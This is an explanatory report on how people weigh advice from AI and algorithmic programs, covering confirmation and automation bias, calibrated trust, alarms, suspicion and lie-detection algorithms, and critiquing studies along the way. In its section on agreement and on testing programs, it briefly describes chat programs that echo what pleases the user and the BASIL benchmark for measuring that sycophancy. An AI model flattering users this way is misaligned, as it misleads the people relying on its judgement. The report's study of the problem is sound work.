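Confirmation bias leads people to give a program more weight when it agrees with them, whereas automation bias leads them to give it too much weight whether or not it agrees. Suppose four clinicians each put the chance of pneumonia at 70%, and the program's evidence is independent of theirs. Each clinician should triple the odds of whichever answer the program gives. The table shows what each would conclude.

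| Clinician | Program says "pneumonia" | Program says "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs both outputs correctly | 88% | 44% |
| Gives all advice too little weight | 78% | 61% |
| Has confirmation bias | 88% | 61% |
| Has automation bias | 95% | 21% |

To identify confirmation bias, an experimenter needs cases where the program agrees with the clinician as well as cases where it disagrees. Using only disagreements, the experimenter can't distinguish confirmation bias from a general reluctance to take advice, because both leave the clinician at 61%, and using only agreements, can't distinguish it from sound judgement. Ideally, the experimenter assigns the two kinds of case at random, because the cases in which a real program disagrees with a clinician are often the difficult ones.

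The experimenter also needs to know the clinician's starting estimate. A final estimate of 88% is correct if she began at 70%. If she began at 50%, she has multiplied the odds by seven instead of three, which is a sign of automation bias.

A record of what the clinician checked also helps tell the two biases apart, especially if she gives only a yes-or-no answer. A clinician with automation bias may fail to open last year's X-ray whatever the program says, while one with confirmation bias will open it when the program disagrees with her and skip it when the program agrees. Giving a program's agreement and disagreement different weight can be reasonable, since a clinician who doesn't know how good the program is may take its disagreement as a sign that it is poor.

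### When recording an opinion changes it

Asking people for their opinion first can make them defend it. Researchers call this commitment bias, and it may partly explain why the veterinary radiologists who judged first so rarely changed their diagnoses. How people record their first opinion probably matters. The quiz players had to agree on an answer with their teammates, which gave them something to defend. Recchia and colleagues asked participants to move a slider and told them to choose 50% if they had no idea, so nobody had to invent an opinion.

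Commitment to an earlier judgment can also look like another bias. A clinician who sticks to the exact probability she wrote down will seem to undervalue all advice. If she sticks only to her diagnosis, she may become more confident when the program agrees but refuse to change it when the program disagrees, which looks like confirmation bias.

The pathology experiment left two weeks between the estimates, which probably made experts less attached to their first answers. But, as with the anchoring results, the gap makes it harder to separate the program's influence from the experts' ordinary inconsistency.

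A better solution is to ask only a random half of the participants to record their opinion first. Suppose 200 clinicians judge a patient with clear lungs, and a program wrongly reports pneumonia. Of the 100 who record an opinion first, 30 diagnose pneumonia at the start and 45 at the end. Of the other 100, 60 diagnose it at the end. Because the groups were random, about 30 of the second group would probably also have diagnosed pneumonia at the start. The program therefore seems to have added about 30 wrong diagnoses when clinicians did not record an opinion and 15 when they did. From this comparison, the experimenter would learn how much recording an opinion changed the result, and a clinic could learn whether doing so protects its patients.

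## How does agreement turn into trust, and is the trust earned?

A clinician who sends a patient home without antibiotics may never learn whether she was right. If he recovers, he may have had a mild pneumonia that cleared up by itself, and if he gets worse, he may go to another clinic. Sometimes the answer is impossible to find out, as when a college rejects an applicant and never sees how well he would have done there. People in this position still have to decide how far to trust a program, and its agreement with their own answers is the only thing they can always check.

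### Trust from agreement

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people use agreement in this way. They asked 301 online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. In each of 30 cases, a worker made a prediction, saw a program's prediction and then gave a final answer. Nobody learned which predictions were right.

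Lu and Yin began with 20 cases on which most people in a pilot study had confidently given the same answer. They divided the workers into three groups, whose programs matched this majority answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. In the last 10 cases, which people found hard to judge, all three programs made the same predictions. Workers who had earlier seen the most agreement switched to the program's answer more often than those who had seen the least, and the trend was similar whether the program was right or wrong. They also thought the program was more accurate, more competent and easier to understand.

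The workers' extra trust was a mistake, because all three programs had been right in 70% of the first 20 cases. The majority was also right in 70% of them, and the program that always agreed with it made the same six mistakes. The program that agreed least was right in those six cases but wrong in six others. Whenever it agreed with the majority, both were right. So workers relied least on the program that could have corrected the most mistakes. The experiment doesn't show how this preference would affect accuracy, because all three programs gave the same advice in the cases used to measure reliance.

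### What one agreement is worth

Suppose a clinician thinks her program is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time). She is 80% sure that a patient has pneumonia, her confidence is accurate, and her errors are unrelated to the program's. A good program will agree with her if both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. A useless one will agree half the time. If the program agrees, Bayes' rule gives

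P(good | agreement) = 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50) = 60%.

If the program disagrees with her, the chance that it is good falls to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50), or 34%. So she has reason to trust it slightly more when it agrees, even if she never learns the diagnosis.

The result changes if the alternative to a good program is an echo, which always returns her own answer. An echo agrees with probability 1, so one agreement lowers the chance that the program is good to 0.74 / 1.74, or 43%. The table gives the chance that the program is good after different results, assuming she is 80% sure in every case.

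| Result | If the alternative is a useless program | If the alternative is an echo |
|---|---|---|
| One agreement | 60% | 43% |
| Ten agreements in a row | 98% | 5% |
| One disagreement | 34% | 100% |

A program's agreement is a reason to trust it only if the program could have disagreed. A pneumonia program that takes the clinician's suspected diagnosis from the request form may largely repeat that diagnosis, and a chat program that tends to say what pleases its user may largely repeat the user's opinion. Batista and Griffiths showed that such a program can mislead even a careful reasoner.

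The value of agreement also depends on how often she is right. If c is her chance of being right and a is the program's accuracy, they agree with a probability of

ca + (1 − c)(1 − a).

If she is guessing, c is 50% and the program will agree with her half the time however good it is, so she can't learn anything about its quality from agreement. If she feels sure but is right in only 40% of such cases, a good program will agree with her less often than a useless one, and an agreement should lower her trust from 50% to 46%. Six of Lu and Yin's first 20 cases were like this, with most people confident but wrong.

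### Agreement on hard cases

By this formula, agreement on cases where people can only guess should have no effect on their trust. *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) found little effect in such cases. The researchers asked 493 online workers to predict whether police would arrest convicted offenders again within three years. Ten of the first 15 cases were hard ones, on which two prediction programs gave opposite answers. The researchers switched between these programs so that the advice matched a worker's own answer in nine, five or one of the ten.

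In the next 15 cases, workers who had seen the program agree with them nine times did not clearly rely on it more than those who had seen it agree once. Those who had seen it agree five times relied on it slightly more, but only if they had not learned the outcomes of the earlier cases. Workers were right in 45% of the hard cases, so they had good reason to ignore the program's agreement.

Agreement made workers more confident in their own ability. Those who had seen five agreements rated their confidence 0.38 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those who had seen one. They had not earned this confidence, because the researchers had shown them whichever program agreed with them. The effect disappeared among workers who learned whether each offender was arrested again.

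Lu and Yin also tested what happens when people learn how accurate the program is. In a second experiment, they told 466 new workers after the first 20 cases that the program had been right in either 50% or 80% of them. Workers then relied more on the more accurate program, and its earlier agreement with them no longer clearly affected their reliance. In the 80% group, workers whose program had often agreed with them still trusted it more, in that they rated it as more competent, but they did not follow it more.

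Lu and Yin suggest that a worker who often disagreed with an accurate program may have concluded that she was the weaker judge. The formula supports this when their errors are unrelated. If the program is right 80% of the time and she agrees with it half the time, she is guessing. If she agrees with it 80% of the time, she must always be right, and has less need of it.

In a third experiment, Lu and Yin varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the program. Disagreeing when confident reduced people's reliance on the program only if they had also been confident when they agreed with it. This result is less secure because the groups differed in how often they agreed with the program. To even the groups out, Lu and Yin dropped 94 of the 402 workers based on how often they had agreed, which can undo the benefit of random assignment.

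### Calibrated trust

Lee and See (2004) call trust calibrated when it matches what the program can do. Overtrust exceeds the program's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Lee and See say good trust also has resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely differences in trust follow differences in capability. A clinician who trusts three programs equally, although they are right 60%, 75% and 95% of the time, has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust is tied to particular functions or situations, as when a clinician trusts a program to read X-rays of adults but not of children.

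Overruling a program helps only if the person has some way of recognising its mistakes, so calibrated trust does not mean following a program as often as it is right. Suppose a program is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases, and a clinician who can't tell which answers are wrong follows it in 90% of cases, chosen at random. She will be right in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of cases. If she followed it every time, she would be right in 90%.

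Raees and Papangelis distinguish trust and reliance from appropriate reliance, which they define as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. A clinician who accepts everything from a 95% accurate program gets good results, but her reliance isn't appropriate by this definition because she would also accept the program's mistakes. The definition seems too strict when she has no evidence of her own. It is a fair standard for someone whose job is to catch the program's errors, since a reviewer who accepts everything catches none of them.

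### Alarms and silence

Many programs alert people only when they detect a problem. Engineers who study alarm systems call it compliance when a person responds to an alarm, and reliance when a person assumes that all is well because there is no alarm. This sense of reliance is narrower than the one used elsewhere in this report. A person may do one readily and the other reluctantly, and a single program can deserve very different levels of compliance and reliance.

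Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. A program raises an alarm for 18 of them, and also for 98 of the 980 healthy patients. If the program raises an alarm, the patient has only a 16% chance of pneumonia, so the clinician should look further before treating. If it doesn't, the chance is about 0.2%, so the clinician can rely heavily on the lack of an alarm unless she has other evidence.

As in breast screening, false alarms are easier to notice than missed cases, so she will probably learn more about the alarms from experience. Agreement through silence is also weak evidence that the program works, because a program that had stopped working would agree with her about every patient she thought was healthy.

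Douer and Meyer apply signal detection theory to measure how much people use both kinds of output. In one of their experiments, 60 students played factory inspectors who had to reject defective items. Each item was a rectangle on a screen, and defective ones tended to be longer. A program showed a red light if it classified an item as defective and a green light if not. With the more accurate of two programs, 82% of the items given a red light and 9% of those given a green light were defective.

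A student who uses the lights well will reject a fairly short rectangle after a red light but only a very long one after a green light. She therefore has two cutoffs, and the distance between them shows how much weight she gives the program. If she uses one cutoff for both, she is ignoring it. The best distance is

(log-odds of a defect after red − log-odds after green) / d′,

where d′ is how well she can tell the items apart without help. The table shows the distances in standard deviations of length.

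| Student's own ability | Program's ability | Best distance | Average distance used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Low | High | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| High | Low | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| High | High | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Students adjusted in the right direction, but those with low ability gave the better program only about half the weight they should have, even after 50 practice items with the correct answer shown after each one. Undertrust therefore doesn't come only from a lack of feedback, so a lack of feedback may not be the only reason when online workers give a program too little weight, as they did with the chat programs in *ChatBench*. The distance combines both lights, so it does not show whether students underused the red or the green.

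### Errors in a different task

A program may be good at one task and poor at another, and a person with specific trust would judge its ability at each separately. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, call this choice independence. For example, how well a program finds fractures should not affect whether a clinician lets it check for pneumonia, provided that the two skills are unrelated.

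They tested this with 611 people who predicted how much water two fictional crops needed. Participants received a simple rule for one crop, which made their predictions fairly accurate. For the other, harder crop, they had to work out a rule from experience. Participants could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to a program. The program gave the best possible predictions for both crops or for only one.

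When the program made systematic errors on the harder crop, people delegated the easier one to it less, although its predictions for that crop were as good as before. When it made errors on the easier crop, they delegated the harder one to it more.

It can be reasonable to trust a program less on one task because it made mistakes on another. A clinician who sees a program miss obvious fractures may suspect poor training data or careless testing, which would be relevant to pneumonia too. She should give this indirect evidence less weight as she gains direct experience of the program's pneumonia readings. This explanation cannot account for the increase in delegation, because errors on the easy crop are no reason to think better of the program on the hard one. People may instead have thought that they and the program had different specialities, but this is a guess that the experiment did not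 test.

Erlei and colleagues also compared small, frequent errors with rare, large ones. They found moderate evidence that people delegated the harder crop more when errors were small and frequent. Perfect predictions were extremely rare in that condition, which seems to have lowered people's confidence in themselves. Their reliance on the program then reflected their view of their own skill as much as their view of the program.

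### Experience with AI

People also bring general beliefs about AI to a program they have never used. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. The pictures hid some of the aircraft's features, and people had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could switch their answer.

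Horowitz and Kahn found that the rate at which people switched their answers after AI advice rose with their background in AI and then fell. They measured background by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. Using their model, they estimated that the switching rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% at the peak and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as aversion to AI among people who know nothing about it, automation bias among those who know a little, and a more balanced attitude among those who know a lot.

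The curve alone does not prove this, because a switch can be right or wrong. The advice was correct only about half the time, so someone who rarely switched may have been judging it well. The rates also include rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer, so they had no reason to switch. The upper end of the curve is based on relatively few people, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31, while the highest score was 0.86.

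Another result is better evidence that experience helps. Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had done badly in practice rounds, and at the cases where these people switched their answer to follow the advice and either corrected a mistake or created one. The share of these switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% among those with little AI background to nearly 70% among those with the most. People who know more about AI may also differ in other ways, such as education, so the survey cannot show that teaching people about AI would help as much.

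### Attitudes to AI

For *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with guidance, which the researchers attributed to AI for some participants and to humans for others. The guidance was right exactly half the time. Both groups followed it equally often and were about equally accurate (66% with AI guidance and 67% with human guidance).

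On average, participants' answers matched the guidance for 30.3 of the 40 faces where it was correct and 17.3 of the 40 where it was wrong. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, but anyone with some skill at the task will match correct guidance more often than wrong guidance, even without reading it. By the paper's baseline, people without guidance are right 67% of the time, so their answers would match the guidance for about 26.8 of the faces where it was correct and 13.2 of those where it was wrong.

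On this estimate, the guidance corrected about 3.5 mistakes per person and caused about 4.1. (The paper also gives an average of about 71% for the chosen faces in earlier research, which would make the guidance look more harmful.) When people would otherwise have disagreed with the guidance, they followed it about 27% of the time if it was correct and only about 15% of the time if it was wrong. The guidance still caused more mistakes than it corrected, because people started with twice as many right answers that it could spoil as wrong answers that it could correct.

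People who were less worried about AI, for example because they disagreed that it was "sinister", were worse at telling real faces from generated ones. This link was statistically significant among people with AI guidance but not among those with human guidance, and Pearson and colleagues suggest that AI may be uniquely able to cause such bias. But a significant result in only one group does not show that the groups differ. The estimate for all participants together was −0.15, close to the −0.19 for those with AI guidance, so the human-guidance group may have shown a similar tendency. Participants completed the questionnaire after judging the faces, so the task could have affected their answers.

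People's own reports were a poor indicator of how much they relied on the guidance. Those who said they always used it matched it on an average of only 49.7 of the 80 faces, compared with 43.5 for those who said they ignored it.

### Testing a program on known cases

A clinic can get better evidence than agreement by testing the program on cases whose correct diagnosis the clinic already knows. In the earlier example, one right answer raises the chance that the program is good from 50% to 64%, and one wrong answer lowers it to 17%. Either result changes the clinician's estimate more than agreement or disagreement would, and neither depends on how good her own judgement is.

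She can test whether a program is an echo by attaching a wrong opinion to a case whose answer she already knows. A good program should still give the right answer about nine times in ten, while an echo will always repeat her mistake. A chat program may also change its answer for a legitimate reason, since a user's opinion can be evidence. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such legitimate changes from sycophancy by presenting a language model with neutral evidence, a third party's opinion or the user's own opinion. Any extra change that occurs only because the opinion is the user's counts as sycophancy.

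A small test can give a misleading estimate of a program's accuracy. If a program gets 18 of 20 known cases right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. With 180 right out of 200, the range narrows to about 85% to 93%. Even 200 cases may not show how far to trust the program when it raises no alarm. If 2% of a clinic's patients have pneumonia, a random 200 would include only about four who have it, too few to measure how often the program misses it. The clinic could add more known pneumonia cases to the test, but it would then have to recalculate how likely pneumonia is among its ordinary patients when the program raises an alarm and when it doesn't.

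The known cases must also resemble the ones the program will face. He, Bharos and Gadiraju warn in *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems* that accuracy measured on one set of data can be unreliable for data of a different kind. A pneumonia program tested on clear images from a teaching collection may do much worse on blurred images from a mobile scanner. If staff know only the overall result, they may trust the program in cases where it has not earned that trust.

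People need to see a program's test results, not just be told that it passed. Horowitz and Kahn described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training. People switched their answers slightly more often on the advice of those described as tested, although both kinds were right only about half the time. The description made little difference to people with below-average trust in AI, so saying that a program has been tested may also fail to persuade those who most need convincing.

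Feedback on individual cases can also mislead. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, workers who learned the outcomes relied on the program less. Among those who had seen the least agreement, final answers matched the program's in 66% of later cases, compared with 76% without feedback. But the researchers had filled the first part of the experiment with cases on which their two programs disagreed, so one program was wrong every time. Workers probably saw the program fail more often than it ordinarily would. Raees and Papangelis found no dependable remedy in the 22 experiments they reviewed. The methods tested improved appropriate reliance in seven experiments, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

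If a clinic can confirm only some diagnoses and checks just those on which the clinician and the program disagreed, it will learn which of them is usually right in a dispute but will never find a mistake they both made. Suppose they agree on 900 of 1,000 patients and are both wrong about 45 of those. A random check of 100 agreements would find about five shared mistakes, so the clinic could estimate that a diagnosis is right about 95% of the time when both agree on it.

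## What makes people suspicious, and of whom?

A clinician who learns that her program missed several known cases of pneumonia has reason to trust it less. But she becomes suspicious only if she can't explain the misses and starts to wonder whether somebody wanted them to happen.

In *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion*, Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield (2014) used a review of research in fields from marketing to neurology to define suspicion as a combination of uncertainty, suspected ill intent and active thought. This thinking is largely a search for other explanations of something that doesn't fit. The researchers also conclude that distrust can trigger suspicion and that trust inhibits it.

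### Suspicion, distrust and algorithm aversion

Four clinicians might ignore the same low pneumonia score for different reasons:

| Attitude | Why she ignores the score | What could change her mind |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | The program has missed many cases | Better results on known cases |
| Distrust | She has concluded that an insurer had the program adjusted to save money | Evidence that nobody adjusted it |
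| Suspicion | She has noticed that one insurer's patients get lower scores, and is trying to work out whether somebody arranged it | An explanation she can check |
| Algorithm aversion | It comes from a program | The same opinion from a colleague |

Not all researchers separate distrust from suspicion this way. *The value of distrust* describes distrust as a kind of uncertainty in which a person thinks the source means to mislead, which is close to Bobko and colleagues' definition of suspicion. It contrasts this with the uncertainty of roulette, where the outcome depends on chance. A program that is right 55% of the time leaves a clinician very unsure, but its poor record alone gives her no reason to think anyone means to mislead her.

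A questionnaire from the US Air Force Research Laboratory's project on suspicion shows how the parts of suspicion can occur separately. It measures people's general tendency to be suspicious with 11 everyday scenarios. In one, a computer starts to run slowly. A trusting person keeps working, while others try to think of reasons for the slowness or worry about a hacker. Someone who is certain that something is very wrong shuts the computer down at once. The researchers count this as paranoia because the person is no longer uncertain.

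### The Air Force experiments

Calhoun and colleagues describe one of the project's experiments, in which 261 students directed a military convoy through a city. In each round, the students chose one of three routes with advice from a program. The researchers warned all of them that enemy agents might have hacked the program. It recommended the best route every time for some students and the worst every time for others. The rest received a mixture of good, middling and bad advice. The researchers expected the mixture to cause the most suspicion because it was the hardest to predict.

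Students were most suspicious when the advice was always bad, and their suspicion was generally in between when the advice was mixed. The differences between the three versions accounted for about 5% of the variation in overall suspicion and 11% of the variation in suspected ill intent. The researchers infer that the quality of advice matters more than its consistency.

The warning about hackers suggests another explanation. A program choosing at random would have a 1 in 729 chance of picking the worst of three routes in all six test rounds, so a student who saw this happen had good evidence of sabotage. But the researchers asked each student about suspicion only once, and roughly a third of the students answered after a single test round, too early to judge whether the advice was consistent. Since every student received the warning, the experiment also cannot show whether bad advice alone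 would make people suspect ill intent.

Bad advice did not increase active thought, which fits poorly with a definition of suspicion that requires all three parts at once. The suspicion score was an average of 20 answers, so a student could score fairly high by suspecting ill intent without thinking much about it.

The researchers also gave some students mental arithmetic, a 15-second limit or both, because they expected busy people to have less capacity for suspicion. Suspicion generally fell as the workload rose, but workload accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Workload had no significant effect on suspected ill intent, although the paper's discussion section reports that it did. It also didn't change how strongly students reacted to bad advice. Students who generally trusted other people were slightly less suspicious, with correlations between −0.15 and −0.21 for every measure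 except uncertainty.

The project's smaller studies suggest that suspicion can spread and fade. In one study, 31 people watched videos of students who might have cheated on a test. They became more suspicious after discussing the videos in a group, particularly if the group included someone the researchers had planted to voice suspicion. In a study of 370 people, preliminary results showed that suspicion rose, levelled off and then fell. The researchers also tried to create suspicion by flashing the words "Be Suspicious" for 13 milliseconds, but this had less effect than they expected.

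### How an arrangement can create suspicion

Suppose the pneumonia program uses a blood test that the clinician hasn't seen. If the program disagrees with her, she can't see why. She may suspect her own reading, the blood sample, the radiographer who ran the program or the company that sold it. Keeping the evidence separate makes the two judgements more independent, but makes their disagreements harder to explain. The clinic could reduce this problem by showing her the blood test after she has recorded her opinion.

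She is more likely to stay suspicious if she can never inspect the evidence. *The value of distrust* links distrust to concealment and a lack of transparency. A company that refuses to explain a score may seem to be hiding something, even if it only wants to protect a trade secret.

Repeated false alarms are different because people can get used to them. In the earlier example, 98 of the program's 116 alarms were false. A clinician who knew this rate would respond less readily to the alarms but would find little puzzling about them. She might become suspicious if the alarms suddenly doubled, or if she learned that the clinic earned money from each follow-up scan.

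These accounts are mostly inference. Calhoun and colleagues note that researchers had not yet tested most of the cues Bobko and colleagues identified, which include unexpected performance and incomplete information. They list one experiment on missing information and another on false alarms, but give no results for either. The false-alarm experiment was also about trust and reliance rather than suspicion. The convoy experiment supports only the claim that consistently bad advice causes suspicion in people who have already heard about a possible hack.

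### Do people correct a program more than a colleague?

If teachers were averse to algorithms, they would correct a wrong mark more when they thought a program had given it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's five answers to an exercise, a list showing which were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, then gave their own mark. The researchers randomly attributed the suggested mark to a colleague or an algorithmic grading system. The suggested mark was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was correct and the fair mark was 2.

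| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance, "program" | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Goulas and colleagues found that teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they thought it came from a program, the opposite of what algorithm aversion predicts. The program label made the remaining error 22% larger after adjusting for differences between the teachers, or about 14% larger without that adjustment. The difference for lenient marks was not significant, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

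The teachers deferred to the program even though they rated it as less able than the colleague in both versions and were, on average, slightly unwilling to let AI grade students' work. A low opinion of a program evidently doesn't ensure that people will check it carefully, even when checking only means counting correct answers.

Goulas and colleagues' explanation is hard to follow, because they attribute most of the effect on harsh marks to teachers seeing the program as more able, which contradicts the ratings. They also collected the ratings after the teachers had given their marks, so teachers may have chosen ratings that justified those marks. The researchers call this part of the analysis suggestive, and it remains unclear why the teachers deferred.

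The face-judging experiment described earlier also found no sign of algorithm aversion, since people followed AI and human guidance equally often. People may still object to being misled about which one they are getting. In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, Morris and Maes (2026) gave 148 people feedback from the same language model during a programming tutorial, but told them different things about its source. According to MIT Media Lab's page of the same name, learners spent less time and effort when told unconvincingly that the feedback came from a human than when told openly that it came from AI. A clinic that passed off a program's opinion as a colleague's could therefore do worse than one that was honest about it.

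### When the program makes a person the suspect

If a program's output conflicts with other evidence, the person deciding may suspect the program, whoever ran it or the person being judged. When a man's driver's licence contradicted a casino's face match, a police officer in Reno suspected the man. A program can also create suspicion directly, for example by classifying someone's statement as a lie.

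von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, trained such a program on 1,536 statements about people's weekend plans, half of them false. It was right 67% of the time. It caught 81% of the lies, but also flagged 47% of the true statements.

The researchers then randomly divided 2,040 people into four groups of 510 and asked each person to judge one statement. The judges knew that half of the statements were lies. They earned 50 pence for a correct answer, and accusing a writer of lying could cost that writer a bonus. One group had no program, and another automatically saw the program's verdict. The third could buy the verdict for 5 pence, and the fourth could ask for it but never received it. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

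| Arrangement | Judges who made an accusation | Lies accused (of 255) | True statements accused (of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 19% | 40 | 58 |
| Verdict shown to everyone | 30% | 94 | 61 |
| Verdict on request | 32% | 83 | 79 |
| Request always refused | 23% | 55 | 63 |

Without the program, people made few accusations, and most of those were wrong. Showing everyone the program's verdict more than doubled the number of lies they caught and added only three false accusations. When people had to ask for the verdict, they made 21 more false accusations than people without the program.

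About a third of the people who could ask for the verdict did so. When the program classified the statement as a lie, 85% of those who had bought the verdict made an accusation, compared with 40% of those who saw it automatically. Asking may not have made people more obedient, because the people who asked may already have been the ones willing to follow a program. Suppose 31% of the automatic group were willing to follow it and accused at the 85% rate, while the other 69% ignored it and accused at the 20% rate of people who never asked. Together they would accuse in

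0.31 × 85% + 0.69 × 20% = 40%

of cases, exactly the rate that von Schenk and colleagues observed.

The people who asked do not seem to have been much more suspicious to begin with. In the group that never received a verdict, those who asked made accusations in 28% of cases and those who didn't in 21%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). After a "lie" verdict, most of those who asked accused the writer, although the verdict came without reasons and they had no means of looking further. This hardly fits the definition of suspicion, since it is closer to deferring to the program than to actively searching for an explanation.

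The researchers describe the low demand for the verdict as algorithm aversion, but people had other reasons not to buy it. The verdict was worth its price only if it raised their chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points, and they had to guess how accurate it was. People who thought the program detected lies better than they did were more likely to ask for its verdict. To show that people avoided the verdict because it came from a program, the researchers would have had to offer some of them a human's verdict on the same terms.

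### The case for useful suspicion

A suspicious clinician may check things that a trusting one would accept. In *Distrust and the positive test heuristic*, Mayo, Alfasi and Schwarz (2023) tested whether distrust has this effect, using the same 2-4-6 puzzle as Batista and Griffiths. This time the rule was any three rising numbers, and people wrote their own sets to test their first guess, which is usually "add two each time". A set such as 8-10-12 fits that guess. Testing one that doesn't, such as 8-10-18, can show that the rule is broader.

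In the first study, 347 people answered questions about how much they trust others, then wrote six sets to test their guess about a rule. In the least trusting quarter, 69% of people wrote at least one set that didn't fit their guess, compared with 49% in the most trusting quarter. Of the people who tried such a set, 17% found the rule, compared with 1% of those who didn't. But the least trusting people were not significantly better at finding the rule than the most trusting.

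In the second study, the researchers showed students a trustworthy or an untrustworthy face, supposedly for an unrelated memory test. Among the 38 students analyzed, 60% of those who saw the untrustworthy face tried to disprove their own guess, compared with 17% of the others. The untrustworthy-face group also found the rule more often (30% versus 6%), but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

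These results suggest that distrust can weaken confirmation bias by making people question their first idea. A distrustful clinician might look for a reason why the patient does *not* have pneumonia. But the second study was very small, and neither study involved an AI program. The puzzle also favors distrustful people, because its obvious answer is wrong. Mayo and colleagues warn that on other tasks, distrust may lead people to find meanings that nobody intended.

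In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) make a different argument for distrust. They object that much research treats trust as the natural reward for a well-designed program. Their example is a program that predicts a person's future illnesses, which a health insurer uses to raise premiums or refuse cover. Even if independent agencies have certified the program, the customer has good reason for distrust, because overestimating risk makes the insurer more money. She may also object to a machine making such decisions at all. The researchers think people can both trust and distrust the same program, for instance by relying on it for the task it was trained for and doubting it elsewhere.

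The insurer's motive gives the customer good reason to ask for an independent check, but it does not show that her score is wrong. Paaßen and colleagues accept that she could be right to distrust an insurer even if it overcharges no one. She could even believe the score and still oppose its use. Their argument is therefore stronger as a defence of her right to question or refuse the arrangement than as advice on how likely she is to fall ill.

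### What suspicion costs

Whether suspicion improves a decision depends on what the suspicious person does next. Suppose a clinician diagnoses 80 of every 100 patients correctly and a program diagnoses 90 correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree about 26 patients, and the program will be right about 18 of them. If suspicion makes her reject the program's answer whenever they disagree, she loses those 18 correct diagnoses and avoids only 8 mistakes. If it instead makes her order a further test that always gives the right answer, she will order 26 extra tests, and 98 patients will get a correct diagnosis, because only the two shared mistakes remain.

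Suspicion also takes time, because it involves active thought. In the example with 116 alarms among 1,000 patients, spending two extra minutes on each alarm would take nearly four hours, most of it on the 98 false ones. The convoy results suggest that people are slightly less suspicious when they are busy, and the study of 370 people suggests that suspicion fades. Staff at a clinic that relies on them to stay suspicious may therefore check less on its busiest days and as the months go by.

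When people wrongly suspect another person, much of the harm falls on that person. Half of the statements in the lie-detection experiment were false, but false claims are probably much rarer in most offices. If 50 of 1,000 insurance claims were false and the program performed as it did in the experiment, it would flag about 40 of the false claims and 447 of the honest ones. A clerk who made an accusation after 85% of these flags would wrongly accuse about 380 people. She could protect most of them by asking for receipts before accusing anyone, but she would have to check 487 claims to find about 40 false ones.
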